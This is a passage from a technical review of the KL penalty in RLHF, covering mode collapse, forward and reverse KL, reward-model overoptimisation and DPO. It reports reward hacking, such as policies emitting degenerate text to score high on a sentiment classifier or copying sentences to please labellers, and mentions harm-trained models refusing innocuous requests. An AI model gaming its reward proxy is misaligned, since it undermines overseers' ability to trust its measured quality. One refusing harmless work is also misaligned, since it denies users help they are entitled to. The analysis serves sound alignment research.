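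They also point to an observation that seems to conflict with the theory. Models trained with RL often find one successful kind of response and stop trying others that might be equally good. For instance, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse innocuous requests. At the Bayesian optimum, two responses with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, so a model that has dropped one of them has departed from the optimum. But two responses rarely have exactly the same reward, and a small β magnifies small differences. At β = 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's relative probability by about 150. A policy that almost always gives the slightly higher-scoring of two responses may therefore be close to the optimum.

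## Whether the penalty keeps outputs diverse

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing distribution collapse. The usual mathematical argument is that the target distribution π* gives some probability to every response the reference model might produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) infers from this that a policy trained with the penalty "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". But that probability can be negligible, like the first reply's 3 in 100 million at β = 0.1 in the three-reply example. Determining how varied the target is requires comparing the probabilities it gives to different responses.

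### The odds between two responses

Dividing one response's target probability by another's cancels Z and leaves

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

The target's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(reward gap / β). At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148. The same gap predicts that labellers would prefer the higher-scoring response only 52.5 per cent of the time. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, the target favours the higher-scoring one by about 148 to 1. At β = 0.001, a value in common use, the factor for the same gap is about 10^43.

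If two responses earn equal rewards, the factor is 1 and their relative odds stay the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. *SAGE* (2026) objects to the penalty for this reason, because a correct line of reasoning that the reference model rarely produces stays rare however often it earns the reward.

When the rewards differ and the reference model favours the lower-scoring response, there is exactly one β at which the two are equally likely:

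β = reward gap / log of the reference odds

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, using a small model that chose among 100 tokens. One good token had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log probability of −4.05, and the other had 1.0 and −5.95. The two should be equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the log probability gap, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy gave the first token more probability at β = 0.15 and the second more at β = 0.10. With more than two good responses, usually no single β makes them all equally likely.

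The effect of a given β depends on output length, because small differences in token probability add up. Suppose the reference model assigns the tokens of one 500-token solution probabilities 10 per cent higher, on average, than those of another. The solutions' log probabilities then differ by about 48 nats, and at β = 0.02 the less probable solution needs 0.95 more reward to become as likely as the other. Two one-word answers with reference odds of ten to one differ by only 2.3 nats, so a reward difference of 0.046 is enough. At the same β, a difference in reward can therefore determine which short answer is more likely but be too small to outweigh the reference model's probabilities for long ones.

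This matters less if people want a variety of methods or ideas, since each method can be worded in a huge number of ways. The odds formula also holds for two groups of responses, as long as all responses within each group earn the same reward, because the probabilities within a group add up. Two proofs can be 48 nats apart while the methods they use are equally common.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from the odds formula that collapse is the correct solution to the penalised objective in two ordinary settings. In the first, rewards vary and β is small, so the target puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring responses. This is hard to dispute. In the second, all correct answers earn the same reward, and the target is still lopsided if the reference model was. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as diverse only if every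 high-reward response has a high probability. If the reference model gives one correct answer 99 times as often as another, a target that keeps those odds is not diverse by their definition, even though training has removed no variety. The penalty's defenders mostly claim that it preserves variety, which is a weaker claim than that it creates variety.

They fix this by changing the reward. They pick one response z that scores well and that the reference model finds likely. Every other response y above a quality threshold then receives z's reward plus β · log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]. This offsets y's lower reference probability, so all good responses become equally likely in the target distribution. Substituting the new reward into the penalised reward cancels π_ref(y) for responses above the threshold and leaves a plain entropy bonus among them. This is harmless when an automatic check defines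 what is good. With a learned reward model it seems risky, because nonsense that scored well would get the same probability as a good answer.

A concentrated target is only one possible cause of lost diversity. The network may also be unable to represent a varied target and learn a narrower distribution instead, or training may fail to reach a target that the network could represent. A developer can fix the target by changing the reward or β, but this may not help if the problem is in the network or the training.

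### Reverse and forward KL

Many researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence instead. Their argument starts from the textbook example of fitting a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks. The reverse KL is an average over the curve's own samples, so minimising it places the curve on one peak, where few of its samples are improbable under the target. The forward KL is an average over the target's samples, so minimising it stretches the curve across both peaks and the gap between them. Reverse KL is therefore called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

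The contrast depends on the bell curve having only one peak. When GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a distribution with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, both directions recovered both peaks. A language model is much more flexible than a bell curve, but that doesn't establish that it is flexible enough to give the same result.

The textbook picture also concerns the distance from the policy to the target π*, whereas the penalty measures the distance to π_ref. With the usual reverse penalty, maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π || π*). Swapping the penalty for KL(π_ref || π) does not turn this into KL(π* || π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that it produces a different target,

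π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. They also prove that training on this objective is not equivalent to minimising the forward KL to any fixed target. The three-reply example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, shows how much the two targets differ.

| Penalty | β | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
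| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.331 | 0.225 | 0.444 |
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.00000003 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.940 |

At β = 0.1 the forward penalty leaves the first reply at 3.5 per cent, about a million times its share under the reverse penalty. As β shrinks, a lower-scoring reply's share falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty and exponentially under the reverse one, so the direction does affect the target. But the variety that the forward penalty preserves includes bad answers. The first reply has the lowest reward of the three, yet it is still more common than the second because the reference model gave it a higher probability. When two responses have equal rewards, both penalties keep their odds under the reference model.

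*ARMOR* (2026) is nearly right that the reverse penalty fails to penalise a policy for dropping valid parts of the reference distribution, but there is a small penalty. Dropped responses add nothing to the average, but their probability moves to the remaining responses, which raises the KL. If a policy keeps one of ten equally common methods and drops the other nine, the KL is log 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.046 units of reward, so a slight reward advantage for one method is enough to outweigh it. The forward KL for the same policy would be infinite.

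More coverage does not always help. In a test on mathematics with a small Qwen model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL, probably because forward KL kept the policy more random than the problems required. The method uses the KL term, unusually, to assign credit to tokens, so the result may not apply to an ordinary penalty.

### A network that cannot represent the target

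Suppose a model can try to solve a problem with algebra, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or with geometry, which succeeds 80 per cent. The reference model uses each method half the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When β is small, the target gives wrong attempts almost no probability and keeps correct ones in the same proportions as the reference model, so the ratio of algebra to geometry is only 9 to 8.

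The network could reach that target only if it stopped making mistakes. If training can change only which method it chooses, each method's expected reward is its success rate, and the two rates differ by 0.1. At β = 0.02, the best available policy then favors algebra by 148 to 1. Equal rewards for correct answers therefore protect variety only to the extent that the network can learn to carry out each method correctly.

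Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group a model's attempts into strategies, sets of attempts that a training update tends to strengthen or weaken together, and give each strategy an effective reward. They prove that if the gap between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to β, the best policy under a fixed KL penalty puts almost all its probability on one strategy. The same holds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that some researchers use to protect diversity. The theorem does not show that ordinary training exceeds this threshold. Huang and colleagues also trained models from two families with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. Accuracy on competition mathematics eventually fell abruptly in runs with either penalty and in runs without one, which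 they attribute to the loss of alternative strategies.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As β approaches zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on the answer being correct. Lowering β should therefore not reduce the variety of correct answers.

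Dymetman argues that a small β still leads to collapse when the network cannot represent the filtered model. Memorising one correct answer is much easier than spreading probability over all correct answers in the right proportions, which requires the network to choose each token based on which continuations will end up correct. When β is small, an easy policy that is almost always correct scores better on the training objective than a varied one that makes more mistakes.

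A toy experiment illustrates the argument. It uses the 27 possible sequences of three tokens, where each token is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its last token matches its first, and the reference model is correct about 35 per cent of the time. Dymetman restricted the policy to choosing each token based only on the one before, so it had no access to the first token when it chose the last. He computed every gradient exactly, without sampling.

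| β | What the trained policy produced |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 000 in 37 per cent of cases, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 in 63 per cent, 111 in 20 per cent, 222 in 14 per cent |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97 per cent |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6 per cent |

In the filtered model, the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 have a combined probability of about 49 per cent. The trained policy had almost stopped producing them by β = 0.2.

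The restriction on the policy explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but not the fall from three to one. A policy of this form can be correct every time only if the first token can always be inferred from the middle one, so it can produce at most three different correct sequences. A policy that divides its probability among 000, 111 and 222, in proportion to their reference probabilities, is just as correct as one that always produces 000. It is also closer to the reference model in KL divergence, so it has a higher penalised score at every β. The restriction allows this policy, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

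Dymetman ran a further test that supports the same conclusion. With the restriction removed, the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed at small β when training began from the reference model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. Starting with a strong penalty and gradually weakening it might therefore preserve more variety than using a small β throughout.

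Fitting the restricted policy to the filtered model by minimizing forward KL would have kept its outputs varied, but only 39 per cent of them would have been correct, barely more than for the reference model.

### Training that misses the target

Gradient ascent can favour one of two equally good answers without any difference in reward. In the simplest case, every response has its own adjustable score, or logit, and a higher logit makes the response more probable. Gradient ascent on expected reward then changes each logit at the rate

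π(y) · [r(y) − average reward]

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and each earn a reward of 1, while all other answers are wrong and earn 0. The average reward is 0.4, so the logits of the correct answers rise at rates of 0.18 and 0.06. The more common answer becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward.

Once every answer is correct, the average update is zero, but training on samples still moves the policy at random. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen et al., 2025) studies a basic algorithm that reinforces whichever correct answer it samples. The paper proves that, on average, these updates never bring the policy closer to an even spread over the correct answers. The process resembles genetic drift, in which one of two equally fit variants eventually disappears by chance.

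d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, reach a similar diagnosis. Binary rewards do not themselves favour concentration, they argue, but a solution with a small early lead gets sampled and reinforced more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead traces collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and rejects weak regularisation as a full explanation. The disagreement is partly verbal, since the feedback comes from following the gradient of that objective.

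The KL penalty does push against this feedback, but it is better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one. Suppose two correct answers had reference probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the policy has drifted to 0.999 and 0.001. At β = 0.02, the penalty adds 0.11 to the reward of the rare answer and subtracts 0.006 from that of the common one. But the rare answer has to appear before training can reinforce it, and a group of 16 samples includes it less than 2 per cent of the time. Even with exact gradients, its logit would rise at a rate of only about 0.0001, hundreds of times more slowly than the logits changed early on, when the gap opened.

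GX-Chen and colleagues give what looks like a clear example, although they present it as evidence about the target. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. They trained it with several values of β and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model preferred.

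But the odds formula predicts that the target keeps the reference odds of 1 and 2 at every β, because both numbers earn the same reward. A policy at the target would therefore still produce 2s, unless the reference model hardly ever chose 2. A run that ended with only 2s cannot have reached the target, because the reference model preferred 1. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* says that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used", but for this task the collapse seems to come mostly from the optimisation.

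Many runs with the altered reward nevertheless produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. But the change also gives a larger reward to whichever answer is less likely under the reference model. This counteracts the early lead that starts the feedback, so the success of the altered reward does not show that the original target was at fault.

### Experiments with and without the penalty

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence in favour of the penalty. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a random graph of 100 nodes. They first trained it to imitate ten random paths for each pair of start and end nodes in the training set, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for any valid path. They measured diversity by counting the distinct correct paths the model found in 100 attempts at the same pair.

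Without the penalty, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs, but its diversity kept falling until it gave only one path per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs then began to fall. With the penalty, it kept producing many different paths but never reached full training accuracy. A stronger penalty led to more diversity and lower accuracy.

The target avoids this trade-off, at least for small β. If the reference model is correct half the time and correct answers earn a reward of 1, the target is correct 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99.995 per cent at β = 0.1. In both cases, its correct answers are as varied as the reference model's. Under Dymetman's general formula, the target is correct 90 per cent of the time at β = 0.45 if the reference model is correct half the time, and at β = 0.23 if it is correct a tenth of the time. The network's limits or the training process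 must therefore have caused the planning model to lose variety under weak penalties. Wang and colleagues also found that a different algorithm, Q-learning, preserved variety at full training accuracy when they rewarded individual steps, so the task itself did not make the trade-off necessary.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared penalties on full-sized models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries on a collection of problems called Bird, and was also tested on a second collection, Spider. Pass@16 is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct. It can fall while single-attempt accuracy rises, if the model makes the same mistake in all 16 attempts at problems it used to solve occasionally.

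| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |

Li and colleagues say that reverse KL "actively accelerates" the loss of earlier abilities by narrowing the policy. On Bird, however, training without a penalty lowered Pass@16 by 7.3 points, and the reverse KL penalty recovered 4.1 of them, slightly more than forward KL did. It recovered nothing on Spider, but Spider was not part of the training, so those scores reflect forgetting as well as lost variety. After training on mathematics, reverse KL lowered the average score over several attempts from 51.8 to 49.6 for Llama, compared with no penalty, and raised it from 67.7 to 68.0 for a Qwen model.

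The comparison also changes the data the penalty is applied to, not just the direction of the divergence. Li and colleagues applied the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon terms only to prompts that the original model already solved reliably (for Llama, in at least six of eight attempts), and they applied no penalty on harder prompts. They computed the forward term on correct answers saved from the original model, so it trained the policy to keep imitating verified solutions. Some of the forward term's advantage probably came from this choice of data.

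When Li and colleagues used the whole training set for both the Jensen–Shannon term and the reward, Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, above the untrained model, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4, below GRPO without a penalty. This eight-billion-parameter model shows the same tension between accuracy and variety that Wang and colleagues found in a tiny transformer.

The amount of diversity that training removes depends partly on how researchers measure it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts with a learned reward model, then counted the distinct ideas in ten answers to a creative prompt. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 after GRPO, a difference far smaller than the standard error of about 0.25. A diversity score based on how similar the answers were in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while variety in wording rose. The altered reward raised the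 number of distinct ideas to 4.14 with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL, but did not restore the variety of meanings.

Pass@k is also flawed as a measure of diversity, because it rises when a model becomes more accurate even if its correct answers become more alike. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which a program identifies which solution each correct answer represents, such as a particular colouring of a graph. They measured how often two correct answers to the same problem differ. Training with verifiable rewards lowered this rate in 14 of 15 comparisons on Qwen2.5-3B. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training, that number fell to as low as 22 with one method.

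Their remedy leaves the reward unchanged. When the model finds a new correct solution to a training problem, the program saves it, and later updates train the model on all the saved solutions equally often. A solution no longer has to reappear by chance before training can reinforce it. The method improved accuracy and variety in models of three sizes, and the gains persisted when d'Aliberti and colleagues combined it with a KL anchor.

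## Whether the penalty limits reward-model exploitation: the experiments

Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to InstructGPT to mitigate overoptimisation, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still gives that reason in 2026. Testing whether the penalty does this requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, because that score keeps rising during overoptimisation. In three early OpenAI papers, people read or rated the output, and the results of all three seem to favour the penalty. A fourth measured the effect more carefully and found that the penalty improved quality no more than stopping training earlier would have.

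### Finished models with and without the penalty

In the mock sentiment task of Ziegler and colleagues, a classifier trained on product reviews supplied the reward. Without the KL penalty, the model continued every story shown in the paper with the same string, which includes the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Another run replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, and its strings varied but were no more readable. Both models scored about +8.0 on average, which means the classifier assigned a 99.97 per cent probability that the text was positive.

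Ziegler and colleagues treated this reward as exact, but the classifier was trained on reviews written by people, which presumably included nothing like this text. Anyone who wanted cheerful prose would say that the policy had exploited the classifier.

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies at a range of β values against an early version of their reward model, then asked human labellers to compare the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters. Policies that had drifted a little from the supervised model were better than it. With further drift, the labellers' ratings were lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted scores corresponded to worse summaries.

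Their most extreme policy had drifted 250 nats from the reference model. The summaries had a limit of 48 tokens, so a typical token was at least 180 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Many of these summaries end with a plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues found a related flaw in another of their reward models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, when they tested it on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories. In about two thirds of cases, the model preferred a summary when "What should I do?" was added to the end.

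InstructGPT provides the most direct test of the KL coefficient β. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with different values of β and had people rate the responses. Ratings were poor at both β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty still improved ratings even though all these runs included pretraining gradients, which protect old abilities.

A later experiment supports this. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO on an ordinary reward model produced a much better policy with the KL penalty than without it. The penalty became unnecessary once the reward model was fine-tuned to be pessimistic, so that it no longer overrated unfamiliar responses. This is what one would expect if the penalty works by limiting the damage from reward-model errors.

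All these comparisons are of policies at the end of training. They show that a finished policy is usually better if something has kept it fairly close to the reference model, but not that a penalty is necessary, since a run without one also starts close to the reference model and could be stopped earlier.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked quality throughout training. Asking people to rate thousands of intermediate policies would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and defined its score as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of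 these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, while recording its gold score. They set β to 0 in all but one set of the PPO experiments. Best-of-n involves no training; it draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

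In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score when they measured distance by the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The scores are relative to the initial policy's average, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The paper calls them α and β, but its β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. For reinforcement learning, the same a worked for every proxy size, while b shrank steadily as the proxies grew. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the initial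 policy.

The constants cancel if we divide each gold score by its peak and each distance by the distance at that peak. If u is the rescaled distance, the rescaled gold score is u · (2 − u) for best-of-n and u · (1 − log u) for reinforcement learning.

| Distance, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Best-of-n, share of peak gold score | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gold score |
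| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

With reinforcement learning, going slightly past the peak loses little of the gain. If the formula holds that far out, the policy loses its whole gain only when the KL divergence reaches 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy scoring responses unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping. The KL penalty is supposed to guard against this kind of error. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, selecting for a high score raises quality by half as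 much as it raises the score, so quality never goes down.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less from training than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of fresh labels, the other remedy that Ziegler and colleagues had tried. If developers split training into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the formula multiplies both the best attainable gold score and the distance at which it occurs by k, assuming that a and b stay the same and the distances from each round add together. These gains can't grow indefinitely, and the researchers expect the formula to break down when the rounds become very short.

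### The penalty as early stopping

In the remaining experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. With a larger β, the policy's KL divergence levelled off during training. But when they plotted the gold score against the KL divergence, the curves for different values of β coincided, so a policy at a given divergence had the same gold score whether it was trained with or without a penalty. They concluded that the penalty's effect on the gold score was "akin to early stopping".

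At the same KL divergence, however, the proxy score was higher with the penalty than without it, so the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. This is why β was set to 0 everywhere else in the paper.

The theory predicts the higher proxy score. For any given KL divergence, the policy with the highest reward is a target distribution π* for some β. A run with a penalty settles near such a policy if it continues long enough. A run without one reaches the same divergence sooner, but part of that divergence comes from changes that don't increase the reward. Ziegler and colleagues had seen this in their sentiment task. After two million samples, their policies' reward was well below the best possible for their divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap.

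This greater efficiency did not raise the gold model's score, so the additional proxy reward seems to have had no value in this experiment. That is awkward for the Bayesian account, in which a policy closer to π* is closer to the distribution the developer should want. When the reward in π* comes from a flawed proxy, π* differs from other policies at the same KL distance from the initial policy partly because it fits the proxy's flaws better.

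Gao and colleagues are less sure of this result than of their others. They repeatedly warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and they mostly used PPO's defaults. The only evidence for the equivalence is that the curves overlap. Two policies with the same divergence and the same gold score could still produce quite different responses, and the paper does not compare the responses.

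They also report that PPO's own limit on each update makes the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. This indirect limit appeared to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, and they say they do not know why.

One possible explanation is that PPO's limit slows the policy's movement away from the initial policy but never pulls it back. Under an explicit penalty, the policy can stay 20 nats from the initial policy for thousands of updates while training replaces changes that earn no reward with changes that raise the proxy reward. With PPO's limit alone, the policy keeps moving, so it gets fewer updates at each distance in which to find the proxy's weaknesses. Nobody seems to have tested this. A clean comparison would need runs with the explicit penalty but without PPO's limit, and every training run in the paper used PPO.

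### Why InstructGPT's ratings may not conflict with this

In InstructGPT's sweep, β = 0 was clearly worse than β = 0.02. In the later experiments, the penalty made no difference to the gold score at a given divergence. Both results can be true if the InstructGPT runs were all the same length.

Ouyang and colleagues report that they trained all their reinforcement learning models for 256,000 episodes, each one prompt and one response, and that longer training did not help their smallest model. They presumably tested this with the penalty at its usual value. If so, the run with β = 0 ended at a point that suited a run with the usual penalty.

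The formula for reinforcement learning shows how this could produce their ratings. Suppose the run without a penalty finishes at twice the distance of the peak, where it keeps 61 per cent of the best possible gain. A run with a moderate β settles at the peak and keeps all of the gain, while a run with a very large β never gets more than a quarter of the way to the peak and reaches 60 per cent. Someone who rated only the finished models would conclude that both extremes were poor and the penalty was essential. But without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so distance grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The unpenalised run therefore reached the peak about halfway through, when its model was as good as the one the moderate-β run finished with.

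Checking this would require rating the unpenalised InstructGPT run at several points during training. Ouyang and colleagues report no such ratings, so the reconciliation is plausible but unproven.

The difference could also come from how responses were judged. Gao and colleagues' gold model is itself a reward model, trained mostly on responses from supervised models, and it may share some of the proxies' errors. The paper acknowledges that correlation between reward models could limit how well its results transfer. If both models overrate a strange response, it counts as good, and a penalty that prevented it would show no benefit. People would notice the strange response, so InstructGPT's human ratings could include a real benefit of the penalty that the gold model could not detect.

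The penalty does not prevent some errors, whoever judges the results. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models, trained with a penalty, learned to copy whole sentences from the source, though the researchers had wanted something better. They copied 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit and 84 per cent for news, probably because copying is quick to check and rarely introduces a mistake. The original model already copied sometimes, so copying more often added little KL divergence. A penalty for drift gives little protection when the reference model already produces the response that exploits the labels.

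### Choosing when to stop

If the penalty is equivalent to early stopping, the choice between them is practical. Either method needs evidence of quality from outside the reward model, because the reward model's score can't show when its errors have begun to dominate. Ouyang and colleagues chose the penalty coefficient β using human ratings.

The same need arises when the reward is a formula. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and rewards them for giving similar answers to rephrasings of a question. A model could earn this reward by always giving the same vague or wrong answer. To prevent this, the researchers used β = 0.05 for long answers with no reference answer. The consistency reward kept increasing as they lowered β, so they advise choosing β by accuracy on a separate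 set of questions, as judged by another language model.

The penalty makes it less important exactly when training stops, because once the policy has settled, another thousand updates should not take it much further from the reference model. Early stopping takes less compute, because it avoids those additional updates and does not need the reference model's probabilities at every update. Its timing does not have to be very precise either. The formula for reinforcement learning implies that a run that continues for 50 per cent too long loses only 11 per cent of its gain.

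Early stopping can also use a better signal than distance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector for reward hacking and uses it to decide when to end a run. With Llama2-7B and an ordinary reward model, stopping this way gave a higher win rate than training with a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4 on two sets of prompts. According to the paper, this is because the penalty leaves the policy too little room to improve. The result supports early stopping as a substitute for the penalty, though it depends on how well the researchers chose β for the comparison.

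### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation

Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence can measure how much a policy has been optimised, and a β or a KL limit can serve as a safety margin, only within a single method. PPO moved much further from the initial policy in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and its gold score peaked at a much larger divergence. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy because it only selects among that policy's own responses. In PPO, each update starts from the result of the last one, and the changes accumulate whether or not they contribute to the reward.

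A policy's KL divergence from the reference model can grow without any optimisation of the reward. Suppose that the reference model writes "but" and "however" equally often, and training produces a policy that always writes "but". Each occurrence adds log 2, or 0.69 nats. A response with ten of them has a divergence of 6.9 nats, more than the 5.9 nats from choosing the best of 1,000 responses, yet the proxy and gold reward models might score it no differently. Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

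The proxy score was a better common scale for comparing PPO and best-of-n. Their gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against it, although PPO's gold score was lower at first and then reached a higher peak. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues had already found that human labellers rated a PPO policy and a best-of-n policy about equally when the two had the same average reward, even though the PPO policy was further from the supervised model.

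The penalty makes no difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence. It looks slightly harmful when policies are compared by proxy score, because a penalised policy needs a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score. It isn't obvious which comparison is the right one, but the penalty shows no advantage in either.

### Direct alignment methods

Some methods use the formula for π* to avoid training a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rearranging the formula gives

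r(y) = β · log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on human comparisons, treating β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the reward. The loss for each comparison is

−log σ(β · log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β · log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)])

where y₁ is the response the labeller preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability.

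Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the human-written ones. As β fell and the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then declined. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, and IPO was the least affected of the three methods.

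Timing mattered here too, as runs with a small β often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The usual training statistics did not predict this decline. For models of a given size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward on human comparisons was clearly related to the win rate.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the general form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data support a rise and fall in win rate with distance, but they don't establish which formula is correct.

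The cause is probably different from the one in ordinary RLHF. DPO's loss directly constrains only the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses. The first wins one comparison with the second and loses another, and the third never appears. If the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the loss is lowest whenever the policy gives the first two responses equal probability. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) therefore have the same loss, although their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.11 and 2.22 nats.

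An actual KL penalty would strongly favour the first policy. DPO has a β and a reference model, and its derivation starts from the penalised objective, but it never measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples. Overoptimisation in DPO is therefore weak evidence against the penalty, though it does show what can happen when the penalty is used only to derive the loss.

In online DPO, the policy generates new responses during training and a reward model judges them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested this at five values of β from 0.1 down to 0.002, and rated the policies with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. The smallest β gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122 compared with 357 at β = 0.1. A weaker penalty improved true quality as well as the proxy's rating. But the smoothed KL divergences were only about 0.9 nats at the smallest β and 0.06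 at the largest. The policies had hardly moved from their starting point, and all of them were probably still in the range where moving further improves true quality, so any restraint would reduce the improvement.

### Distance and direction

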